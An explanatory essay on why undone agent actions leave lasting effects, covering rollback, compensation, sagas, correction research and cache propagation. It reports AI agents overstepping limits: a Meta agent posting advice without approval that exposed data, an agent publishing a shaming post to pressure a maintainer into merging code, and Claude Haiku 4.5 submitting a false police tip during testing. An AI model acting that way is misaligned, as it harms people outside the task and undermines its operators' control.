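# Why an AI agent's undone action can still have permanent effects

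## What does it mean to undo an action, and where does a rollback stop?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools as well as producing text. Each request it makes to a program is a tool call, which might read a calendar or move an appointment in it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use the word "agent" only for systems whose multi-step plans have observable side effects, such as written files and sent messages. Many of these side effects can be undone in some way, such as through a version history, a trash folder or a refund. An undo can work exactly as designed and still leave effects behind, which are called the action's residue.

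Suppose an office worker asks an agent to tidy a shared calendar. Just after 9:00 the agent moves a Thursday client meeting to Friday, and the calendar sends the client a notice of the change. At 9:10 the client's scheduling software picks up the notice and buys a nonrefundable train ticket for Friday. At 9:20 the worker spots the mistake and presses undo, which returns the entry to Thursday with the same room, guests and notes. The undo worked correctly, but it could not reverse the ticket purchase, so the client has still paid for a useless ticket.

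### Three meanings of "undo"

Undoing an action can mean three things. Restoration returns a system to an earlier state, as a rollback does to a calendar or a database. Compensation is a new action meant to offset the earlier one, such as a refund or a correction notice, and it leaves both on record. Counterfactual undo would bring the world to the state it would have been in had the action never happened. People who press an undo button usually hope for this third result. Software offers restoration or compensation, and whether either achieves the same result depends on what else happened in the meantime.

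A refunded payment shows how much restoring an earlier state can differ from reaching the state that would have existed without the action. Suppose an account holds $1,000 on Monday, when an agent pays an $800 invoice that the owner had already paid. On Wednesday an insurer tries to collect a $300 premium. Only $200 is left, so the bank rejects the debit and charges a $25 fee, and the insurance lapses. On Friday the supplier refunds the full $800, which brings the balance to $975. Restoring Monday's state would make it $1,000. Had the agent never paid, the balance would be $700 and the owner would still have insurance. Even after a full refund, the owner is worse off than if the agent had never paid, because the extra $275 in the account doesn't make up for the lost insurance.

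Colombo and Pace (2011) point out in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* that, even without a fee or a lapsed policy, an account with a transfer that was later reversed by a second transfer differs from one that never took part in a transfer. They reserve "rollback" for a perfect reversal that leaves no evidence of the original action or of the reversal, whereas compensation keeps the evidence and adds a correction. For AI agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) conclude in *Can You Undo It?* that the existence of a refund or delete operation does not by itself show that an action's consequences are bounded.

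Distinguishing the three meanings also explains why recent papers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification the same way because a cancellation message can follow it. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a sent email as its example of a side effect that is not compensable. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the highest of their five classes, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Both views fit the same facts. A correction offsets the first email well enough for many purposes, but the recipient will still have read it.

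For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements:

- A full record of the prior state must exist, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's intervention.
- No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The calendar undo met the requirements about the record and the authority. It failed the requirement about the outside party, and the worker could not see that from the calendar.

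Zhai and colleagues use a more lenient test. They call an action *a* reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

In words, running the action and then its inverse has the same result as doing nothing. One of their examples is creating a file and then deleting it. The equation describes two actions run back to back, but in practice time passes between them. If a backup program copies the file in that time, or a colleague opens it, deleting the file still removes it from the folder, but the backup copy or the colleague's knowledge of the file remains. The equation can hold for a tool in general and fail for a particular use of it, which is why formal tests of an undo compare what happened with what would have happened without the action.

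### The recovery boundary

A rollback can restore only what somebody saved and can overwrite. The set of things a rollback actually restores is its recovery boundary. Everything beyond that boundary, including people and other organisations' systems, is the outside world.

Even on a single machine, a rollback can restore less than a user would guess. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, they had to define what counted as the state. They included the latest version on the branch, the changes waiting to go into the next version, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. They left out Git's internal history of where branches had pointed, its leftover objects and its index timestamps. In SQLite, a small database program, they had an agent tool create a table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted the table.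 An empty internal table that SQLite uses to track the numbering stayed behind. That leftover is trivial, but it means that "exactly restored" has no definite meaning until someone defines what the state includes.

Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's context and beliefs from the state of the world. An operator can always roll back the context and beliefs by cutting the context short, but can roll back the world only in part. Rolling back the agent's memory has its own risks, since an agent with no record of an action may repeat it. Residue, however, is mostly a matter of the state of the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, notes that outside effects, such as a payment in a bank's ledger or a message in someone else's inbox, often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them.

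*Always-On Agents* also suggests that rollback has had little attention. Of the 435 works it coded, 27 expose any rollback mechanism. The count covers research literature, not products, so it is weak evidence of how many commercial agents lack an undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks at several systems that do have recovery mechanisms and concludes that each makes its recovery boundary explicit, but none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already gone out to external services.

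According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, extending the boundary to include those services would require every operation *o* committed since an earlier checkpoint σ₀ to have an inverse operation *o*⁻¹ that restores the external state. If even one operation lacks an inverse, the system cannot return from its current state σ to σ₀. The paper acknowledges that current production systems fall furthest short of its specification on this requirement.

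### What happens when one party rolls back alone

Computer scientists worked out the consequences of a partial rollback long before there were AI agents. They were studying programs that run on different machines, exchange messages and sometimes crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the basic scheme. Each program periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, in storage that survives a crash. After a crash, the program restarts from a checkpoint and loses whatever it did after that point. This causes a problem if the program sent messages during the lost period, because other programs have already received them.

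The joint state of all the programs is consistent if, wherever one program's state reflects the receipt of a message, the sender's state reflects having sent it. A consistent state can include a message that one program has sent and another has not yet received, because that message is still in transit. But in a correct run, no program can receive a message that nobody sent.

The calendar example has three parties. A is the agent together with the calendar it writes to, B is the client's scheduling software, and C is the railway's booking system. B and C are downstream consumers, which means they read the result of an action and may act on it.

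| Time | Event | A's state | B's state | C's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A saves a checkpoint | Thursday | Thursday | No ticket |
| 9:01 | A moves the meeting and sends notice *m*₁ to B | Friday; *m*₁ sent | Thursday | No ticket |
| 9:10 | B receives *m*₁ and sends order *m*₂ to C | Friday; *m*₁ sent | Friday; *m*₁ received, *m*₂ sent | No ticket |
| 9:11 | C receives *m*₂ and sells the ticket | Friday; *m*₁ sent | Friday; *m*₁ received, *m*₂ sent | Ticket sold; *m*₂ received |
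| 9:20 | A rolls back to 9:00 | Thursday; nothing sent | Friday; *m*₁ received, *m*₂ sent | Ticket sold; *m*₂ received |

Every row down to 9:11 is consistent. At 9:01, for example, *m*₁ is in transit, which the rule allows. The 9:20 row is inconsistent because B has received a message that, according to A's state, A never sent. Each party's state still makes sense on its own. A is in the state it was in at 9:00, so inspecting A alone would reveal no fault in the restoration, and B and C agree with each other. But no correct run of the three systems could have produced this combination of states.

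The notice *m*₁ is now an orphan message, one whose receipt survives although the sender's recovered state has no record of sending it. One way to remove an orphan is to roll back the receiver as well. If B returns to its state before 9:10, it is consistent with A again, but C now holds an order that B's restored state has no record of, so C would have to roll back too. Elnozahy and colleagues trace the same cascade through three processes, where the failure of one forces a second and then a third to return to earlier checkpoints. In the worst case, known as the domino effect, every process returns to its starting point and loses all its work. Colombo and Pace give an everyday example in which one transfer puts 100 euros into an account and another then takes 90 euros out. If the first transfer fails, the second may fail for lack of funds.

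Programs can avoid the domino effect by coordinating their checkpoints, so that a consistent set of saved states always exists. They can also log unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, and replay them in the original order after a crash. A recovering sender then sends the same messages again, so no receiver is left with an orphan message.

Neither remedy carries over easily to an agent's mistake. Coordinated checkpoints require all the parties to belong to one recovery scheme, and an office calendar, a client's software and a railway do not. Replay has a deeper problem because it was designed for crashes, after which everyone wants *m*₁ to have been sent and replay makes that true again. When the agent has made a mistake, the worker wants *m*₁ never to have been sent, and replaying it would give the three systems a consistent history but leave the meeting on Friday.

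Compensation can keep all the states consistent with one another. Suppose A keeps its record of *m*₁ and sends a new notice, *m*₃, moving the meeting back to Thursday. A has then sent two notices and B has received two. Elnozahy and colleagues require only that the recovered state *could* have arisen in a correct run, even if it never did, and a correct run could include moving a meeting and then moving it back. The ticket is still sold, but the new notice gives B a reason to try to cancel it, which silently restoring A would not have done.

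### Output that nobody can take back

Some receivers cannot roll back under any scheme. Elnozahy and colleagues call such input and output devices the "outside world". A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed. So before a system sends output to such a device, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent the output, despite any later failure. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

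The bank has to record the withdrawal in durable storage before the cash machine dispenses the notes. Otherwise, a crash a second later could bring back the old balance after the customer has taken the cash. This precaution slows the system because every output has to wait until the state that produced it is saved, and the survey treats that delay as one of the main measures for comparing recovery methods.

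A correct solution to the output commit problem guarantees that the bank's records match the cash the customer received, but not that the machine should have paid it out. If an agent asks for the wrong amount, the solution ensures that the wrong amount stays on record, and somebody then has to compensate for it.

### Compensating transactions and sagas

The computer scientist Jim Gray, then at Tandem Computers, gave the classic account of compensation in *The Transaction Concept* (1981). He describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect, and derives the idea from contract law. The parties to a contract can annul it only if it was illegal to begin with. Otherwise they adjust a bad contract through further, compensating transactions. Similarly, once a database transaction has committed, only new transactions can alter its effects. If a firm has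 underpaid somebody, for example, it makes another payment for the difference.

Gray found the same principle in bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books. They annotate an error and make a compensating entry, so the books remain a complete history of the business. In this view, the trace that compensation leaves is an advantage, because a perfect rollback of the $800 payment would have left the owner unable to explain why the insurance lapsed.

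Gray sorted actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, and must do so if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane wing, cannot be undone. Gray illustrated the difference with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo his entry, but it could not undo his killing of the Minotaur, which was not a protected object. Gray's rule was to defer real actions until the transaction commits. This is an early form of staging, which means holding back an action's outside effects until someone or something has checked and released it.

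Deferral stops working when a task involves other organisations over several days. Gray's example was a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with a separate company, so the travel agent cannot abort it unilaterally and must instead run a compensating transaction, such as cancelling the reservation. Gray proposed that every completed step should log the name and details of its compensating transaction. If all else failed, the compensation might just send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray also noted that other parties can see the individual bookings before the whole trip is settled, so the trip loses the all-or-nothing property of a transaction.

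*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gave this arrangement the name it still has. The aim was to improve performance, because a long-running transaction holds database resources and delays shorter transactions that need them. A long transaction is a saga if a programmer can write it as a sequence of smaller ones that can interleave with other transactions. The database system then guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution". They amend the execution rather than erase it, because other transactions run between the steps and can read a result that the saga later cancels. Cancelling that result doesn't undo what those transactions did with it.

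Colombo and Pace describe a saga at an online bookshop. The shop takes the books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the parcel, then restores the stock count and emails the customer. These compensations run in roughly the reverse order of the original steps, and each runs only if the step it compensates for had finished. If a compensation fails, a human operator has to step in. If the customer cancels after the parcel has shipped, the only compensation is an apology.

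Sagas are harder to apply to agents than to the bookshop, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The bookshop's programmers know every step of an order in advance, so they can write the compensating transactions beforehand. Gray thought this would be no great burden, because most applications already had such transactions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM, an earlier system that brought sagas to AI agents, prompts a language model to find the compensating operation for each tool call, which exposes the recovery itself to the model's errors. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that when several agents work at once, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with what the others have done.

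Zhai and colleagues add that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, the cost of compensating is unavoidable. A better planner or a stronger model cannot lower it. The proof follows in a line or two from their definitions, so the result is mostly a reminder, but they draw reasonable practical advice from it, which is to reduce the cost by changing the tools or postponing the steps that cannot be undone.

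### How an action becomes final

When exactly does a rollback stop being possible? Colombo and Pace call that moment commitment and describe three kinds.

In explicit commitment, a system deliberately discards its recovery data because keeping so much of it would cost too much, as when an email service empties the trash folder after thirty days. Accidental commitment happens when an unexpected event damages the recovery data. Gray again used a fairy tale as an example. Hansel and Gretel left a trail of crumbs to find their way home, but a bird ate the crumbs, which Gray called the first log failure.

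Interaction commitment occurs when two processes interact and have no common recovery line, meaning no pair of saved states that are consistent with each other. The bookshop can roll an order back as long as its computers deal only with one another. Once it places the shipping order with an outside courier, it cannot, because it has no power to restore the courier's records. Even owning the courier company would not help much, because the van may already have left and restoring records does not reverse a physical delivery.

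For agents, interaction commitment is the hardest of the three to notice. A system's owner decides when to discard old versions and can publish the date, and testing a backup will reveal damage to it. Interaction commitment can happen without a decision by the agent's owner and may leave no trace on the owner's side. In the calendar case, it happened at 9:10, when the client's software received the notice, but the undo button looked the same before and after.

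### Where residue comes from

- People read the result of an action and believe it or act on it, and the undo does not change what they know or have done.
- Other programs pick up the result and pass it on, beyond the recovery boundary.
- The rollback wipes out intervening work, the legitimate changes that others made between the action and its reversal.
- The restored agent has no record of what it did and does it again.
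- The compensation has effects of its own, such as a cancellation fee or a second confusing message.
- Nobody saved part of the earlier state, or the saved copy has since gone.
- During the undo delay, the time between the action and its reversal, something that should have happened did not, like the insurance payment that bounced.

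## What remains when people have already acted on it?

People often act on what an agent has done. Suppose that at 10:00 a company's recruiting agent emails a job candidate a rejection meant for somebody else and attaches her interviewers' notes. At 10:40 the candidate accepts an offer from another firm. She also reads that one interviewer thought she was hard to work with, and she forwards the email to a friend, who decides not to apply. At noon a recruiter notices the mistake, sets the candidate's file back to "offer pending" and writes to apologise.

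The file is back to how it was at 9:59, but the message still has effects because people acted on it, learned from it and passed it on. The candidate has signed a contract elsewhere, she knows what the interviewer thought of her, and her friend may never hear about the apology. A correction repairs some of these effects more than others.

### Taking the message back

Some mail and chat programs let a sender recall a message, within limits. Gmail's "undo send" is a brief form of staging. It holds an email for up to 30 seconds, and an email undone in that time is never sent. Microsoft Outlook can try to delete an email that has already arrived, but only from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation, so the recruiter could not have used it on an email to an outside candidate. WhatsApp can delete a message from the recipient's phone, but it leaves a notice there that the sender deleted something.

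Deleting a message that somebody has read removes only the text. If Outlook had deleted the rejection at noon, the candidate would still have believed the company had turned her down, and she would have had no email to check. A recall therefore also needs a correction, unless the sender can be sure nobody has seen the message.

### When somebody has acted

A correction can stop people who have not acted yet. If an agent wrongly marks an order as paid, a prompt correction can stop the parcel from being shipped. Once the parcel has shipped, the seller has to ask the customer to send it back, and somebody has to pay for the return. Reversing the effects now depends on other people's consent. If a job candidate has signed with another firm because of an agent's mistaken message, she and that firm decide whether she can leave the contract, and she may no longer want to.

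An agent's mistake is harder to repair when it stops people from doing something than when it leads them to buy something, because inaction leaves so little evidence. A shipped parcel has a tracking number and a payment has a bank record. But someone who decided not to apply for a job left no trace in the company's systems, so the recruiter does not know whom to write to. An organisation that counts only the transactions it has to reverse will miss these decisions.

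A case at Meta shows that retracting a message can make little difference once somebody has acted on it. The Information described the incident in March 2026, based on internal communications and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its advice on the forum without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee acted on the advice, and for over two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

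The agent only posted advice on a forum, and anybody with the right permissions could have deleted the post in seconds. But the employee who trusted the advice was able to open up the data. Once they had done so, deleting the post would no longer have helped, and Meta had to close off the data separately.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". If that is right, the lasting harm was small because employees did not misuse their access, not because of the repair. Closing off the data stopped further reading but could not affect what people had already read.

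### When somebody has learned something

A correction can only fix a belief that is false. The interviewer did think the candidate was hard to work with, so the recruiter has nothing to correct. The recruiter can apologise to the candidate or ask her to delete the notes, but she will still know what the interviewer thought. Sometimes true information can be made useless by changing the fact. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the owner can change the password, but nobody can do the same for a medical diagnosis or a colleague's opinion.

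The sender of false information can correct it, but people often go on using the information after they learn it was wrong. Psychologists, who have studied such corrections since the 1980s, call this the continued influence effect.

In the best-known experiment, published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the closet where the fire started, and a later one corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. For comparison, another group read nothing about paint or gas. Everyone then answered questions that required inference, such as why there had been so much smoke. Many who had read the correction still blamed the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction when asked about it directly.

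A test of counterfactual undo for beliefs compares people who saw a false report and then a correction with people who never saw the report. If the correction worked completely, both groups would give the same answers.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, in which each part helps to explain the others. The paint and gas explain the smoke, so a correction that removes them leaves the smoke unexplained, and people tend to fall back on the old cause when they have no other. Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied on the paint and gas much less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, arson.

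The same reasoning applies to the recruiter's email. "Please disregard our previous message" withdraws the rejection but leaves the candidate to guess why she got it, and she may suspect that the company was undecided about her. "We sent you another applicant's rejection by mistake, and your offer still stands" explains the first email and confirms her offer.

### How much of a false belief survives a correction?

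*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of the misinformation, and the remaining effect was *r* = −0.05 (*p* = 0.045).

This is a small number. A correlation *r* between two groups of equal size converts to a difference in standard deviations by the formula

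*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

which here gives about −0.10. Suppose one picks at random a person who received the misinformation and its correction, and another who never received the misinformation. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the corrected person will be the more misled of the two about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean that the correction had worked completely. The *p*-value is also only just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that the average differs from zero is not strong.

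The average covers a wide range of cases, though. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the audience had attributed the misinformation to a credible source, when the misinformation had been repeated before the correction, or when the correction came after a delay.

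*How to Unring the Bell*, an earlier meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, found that corrections have a moderate effect on belief. Appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to credibility, which fits the results of the warehouse experiment. Rebuttals after the misinformation also worked better than warnings before it. This is a reason to doubt that a standing notice such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" can replace a specific correction when an agent makes an error.

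Walter and Murphy also found that real misinformation was harder to correct than examples made up for an experiment. A laboratory participant has no stake in a fictional warehouse, so the small average from the experiments may understate how much of a real mistake's effect remains after correction.

Researchers still disagree about how well correcting false claims about science works. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin put the average effect of corrections at *d* = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so the data could not rule out an average effect of zero. L. H. Butler and colleagues disputed this in a comment whose title states that such corrections are effective. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) explains that the meta-analysis had combined several kinds of study, including studies of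 debunking, belief updating and continued influence.

Comparing corrected people with people who got no correction shows whether the correction helped, but finding out whether any effect remains requires a comparison with people who never encountered the false claim. A correction can easily help and still leave some of the claim's effect in place, just as a refund can return most of a customer's money and still leave the customer worse off.

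How much of this applies to agents depends on the message. People's worldviews rarely affect what they believe about the date of a meeting, so if an agent sends the wrong day, a clear notice from the same calendar will correct nearly everyone. The lasting effects will come from what people did before the notice arrived, such as buying a train ticket. An accusation against a named person is much harder to correct, because readers may already have taken sides on the issue behind it and may have forgotten where they read the accusation by the time a correction appears.

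### When somebody has passed it on

A correction has to reach the same people as the original message, and the sender usually doesn't know who they are. Suppose every direct recipient of the message also receives the correction, and each person who passed on the message passes on the correction with a probability of 0.8. The correction then reaches 80% of the people one step further away, 64% of those two steps away and 51% of those three steps away. In general, it reaches a share *q*ᵏ of the people *k* steps from the direct recipients, where *q* is the probability of passing it on. The value of 0.8 is invented and probably too high, since people are often more interested in sharing a mistake than its correction.

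People can pass a message on and change it as they do. Both happened with a message about Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to the library. The account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. When Shambaugh rejected the proposal, the account replied with a link to a post it had written about him, as the programmer Willison (2026) recounted on his blog. The post named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

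In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He could not delete the post, so he spent hours that day writing his own account in response. He later judged that this had worked "for now".

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side. These appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where readers had come through his own post or the full discussion of the code. The estimate is informal and comes from the person the agent attacked, and some commenters may simply have disagreed with Matplotlib's policy that a human must be involved in new code. Still, one would expect this pattern if a correction mainly helps the people who see it.

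The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the affair, and its article included several quotations from Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Shambaugh guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotations, and that it had invented some because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced the quotations and took the article down, and its senior AI reporter apologised. But Shambaugh could still link to an archived copy. Even if the agent had completely withdrawn its own post, the invented quotations would have remained, because they were in an article that other people had published.

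The retraction also misled some readers. Ars Technica said the story had not met its standards, and they took this to mean that the agent had never attacked Shambaugh. He therefore asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had withdrawn the article. Because the retraction gave no specific reason, these readers supplied their own, much as the warehouse participants had to find their own explanation for the smoke.

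The agent was a poor source for a correction. Corrections work better when they come from whoever made the original claim, and here that was an account that at first had no identifiable person behind it. The agent later apologised, according to *Misaligned PRs*, a blog post about the affair. But it also kept submitting code and posting about its experiences. Its operator came forward only after the original post, the replies and the news coverage had spread.

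Shambaugh thought he was unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an agent, understood how such agents work, and had time to respond immediately. Most people an agent might accuse would have none of these advantages. The maintainers later decided that the code improvement was too fragile to merge, whoever had written it, but that decision did not settle what people thought of Shambaugh.

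### When nobody acts

A false message can also stay uncorrected for months and do almost no harm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

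The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and said in a statement that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune. The tip had stood for 81 days. Police officials then met representatives of Anthropic, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026). The known remaining effects are therefore a spam entry, some hours of officials' time and whatever distress the news caused the victim's family.

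Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The police's account of the Philadelphia tip supports this, but the impact was small because the tip didn't reach a detective. If the model had done exactly the same thing and the tip had reached one, 81 days would have been long enough to interview people and raise a family's hopes, and an email from Anthropic in October could not have undone any of that.

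At Meta, by contrast, the exposure lasted only a little over two hours, but it was serious because an employee trusted the advice and had the access to carry it out. How long an action takes to undo is therefore a poor guide to what effects remain, unless we also know what the recipients did in that time. The agent could not have known what they would do when it acted. It also could not safely count on a spam filter, because the better an agent writes, the more its messages resemble the ones people are supposed to act on.

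### What this means for undo delay

One way delay does harm is by giving people time to act before a correction arrives. This harm increases in steps. In the recruiting example, a correction at 10:30 would have kept the candidate, but one at 10:41 would have been too late. Whether the recruiter wrote at 10:41 or at noon made little difference to her contract, although it may have mattered for the friend. The sender cannot predict these steps, because they depend on when other people read their email and decide what to do.

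The effect on belief is probably more gradual. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections lose force after a time lag, but they compared studies that also differed in other ways, so their finding cannot establish a deadline of an hour or a day. An agent that repeats its mistake in a reminder every morning leaves it uncorrected for longer, and the repetition also makes it harder to correct.

If everyone who saw the message promptly gets a well-explained correction, the experiments give good reason to expect that most of them will end up believing the truth. This is a reason to send the correction before restoring the records. A recruiter who spends twenty minutes restoring the candidate's file before writing to her has delayed the correction for work that could wait.

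## What remains when other programs have already acted on it?

Programs often act on new information within a second, whereas people can take hours to read a message and decide what to do about it. Few programs check whether the information makes sense.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to keep its product database up to date. At 14:00 the agent misreads a supplier's email and changes the status of a bicycle helmet from "on sale" to "recalled". At 14:20 an employee notices and changes it back. This restores the record exactly, but six other programs have already used the wrong value.

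### How one write reaches other systems

- The shop publishes each change to an event stream, a running log that its other programs read. At 14:00 the warehouse's program reads that the helmet is "recalled" and cancels 40 orders.
- The shop also sends a webhook, an automatic notice from one program to another, to an online marketplace. The marketplace's program takes down its listing for the helmet.
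- The website has a cache, a store of recent copies that saves it from querying the database for every visitor. At 14:01 a customer opens the helmet's page, and the cache keeps that copy, with the recall on it, for an hour.
- At 14:10 the shop updates its search index, the list that matches search words to products, and the helmet drops out of the results.
- At 14:12 a customer-service agent looks up the helmet to answer a question. It tells the customer to stop wearing it and saves the recall in its notes.
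- At 14:15 a scheduled job, a program that runs at set times, finds a recalled product and emails a safety warning to the 600 people who bought one.

The correction at 14:20 does not reach all of these programs, and it reaches some much later than the error did.

| Route | Does the correction follow the same path? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Event stream | Only if the fix produces a new event | Within seconds, though the orders stay cancelled unless the warehouse's program can reinstate them |
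| Webhook | Only if the shop sends a second notice and the marketplace's program can handle it | Seconds, or days if a person must approve the new listing |
| Cache | Yes, when the saved copy expires | At 15:01, or earlier if somebody empties the cache |
| Search index | Yes, at the next update | Minutes for the shop's own index; for a public search engine, whenever it next visits the page |
| Another agent | Only if it looks up the helmet again | Possibly never |
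| Scheduled job | No | Never |

The scheduled job is the easiest to overlook. When it runs again at 14:30, it finds no recalled products and sends no emails. The database is right and the job has worked as designed, but 600 people still believe their helmets are dangerous. If the employee had noticed the mistake at 14:14, none of them would have received the email.

Whether a correction reaches the event stream depends on how somebody makes it. If the employee edits the helmet's record in the usual way, the warehouse's program will read the new status within seconds. But if an engineer restores the database from a backup, this may bypass the software that publishes changes, which would leave the warehouse with an orphan message. In *Remediation*, a blog post on recovering from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly recommends retracting errors in such a log by publishing corrected events. The wrong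 event stays in the log, so a program that later rereads the log from the beginning will read the recall before the correction.

Notices can also arrive in the wrong order. If the marketplace's server is down at 14:00, the shop's system will resend the recall later, and it may arrive after the correction. The marketplace then ends up with the wrong status even though it received both notices. Numbering the notices solves this, as long as the marketplace compares the numbers at the moment it updates the status.

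A large outage at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, began in October 2025 because a program relied on an outdated check. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the program, which updates the internet addresses of the DynamoDB database service, checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays. During the delay, a second copy of the program installed a newer plan, which the first copy overwrote with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty.

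### A cached record that outlasted its withdrawal

Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes how the workplace chat service had an outage on 30 September 2021 because other companies' caches still held a record Slack had withdrawn.

Computers find slack.com through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. Internet providers and companies such as Google run programs called resolvers, which look up addresses for users and cache the answers. Slack was adding DNSSEC, an extension that lets resolvers detect tampering. Under DNSSEC, Slack signs its own address records, and a "DS record" published among the records for all .com names makes resolvers check those signatures.

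Slack's engineers turned on signing, tested it for three hours and then published the DS record. Soon some users could not connect. The engineers withdrew the DS record, but nearly an hour later the error rate had not changed. So they also turned off signing to restore the last working configuration, and the outage became much worse.

Slack's engineers had believed that resolvers never cached DS records for .com names, but resolvers cache them for 24 hours by default, and Slack could not change that setting. Resolvers that still had the withdrawn record required signatures that Slack had just removed, so they returned no address for slack.com. Slack had restored both of its own settings to their earlier values, but these resolvers now saw a DS record without signatures, a combination that had not existed at any point before the rollback.

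Slack had already done the same rollback twice without making things worse. On 7 and 8 September it turned signing on, then turned it off again when users reported problems. Those rollbacks did no harm because Slack had not yet published the DS record, so no resolver could have cached it. From inside Slack, the third rollback looked like the first two, which is a reason to be careful about assuming an undo is safe because it has worked before.

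To speed up the correction, Slack had to ask internet providers and other operators to clear its records from their caches. Google and Cloudflare have public web pages for this, and Google's resolver keeps DS records for only six hours anyway. Users of smaller resolvers had to wait. The outage lasted 24 hours and affected less than 1% of Slack users.

Slack also considered turning signing back on, but the rollback had deleted some of the keys. Amazon, which managed the keys, later confirmed that one of the replacements would have differed from the original, and Slack concluded that resolvers would have kept rejecting its answers. Amazon's web console displays a warning to anyone who turns off signing, but Slack's engineers didn't see it because they made the change through Terraform, a tool that manages such settings as code. An agent using the same kind of tool would probably miss the warning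 too.

### An old story that came back as news

A stale copy can also do harm years after everyone has forgotten it. In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008 the article reportedly appeared in a list of most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. It seems to have carried no date tying it to 2002. A Google News program found the article and indexed it, as Carvalho, Klagge and Moench recount in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2009). The next morning an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and took it for current news.

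| Time on 8 September | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee sends a summary to a Bloomberg service for investors | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
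| 11:29 | Bloomberg posts a correction | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

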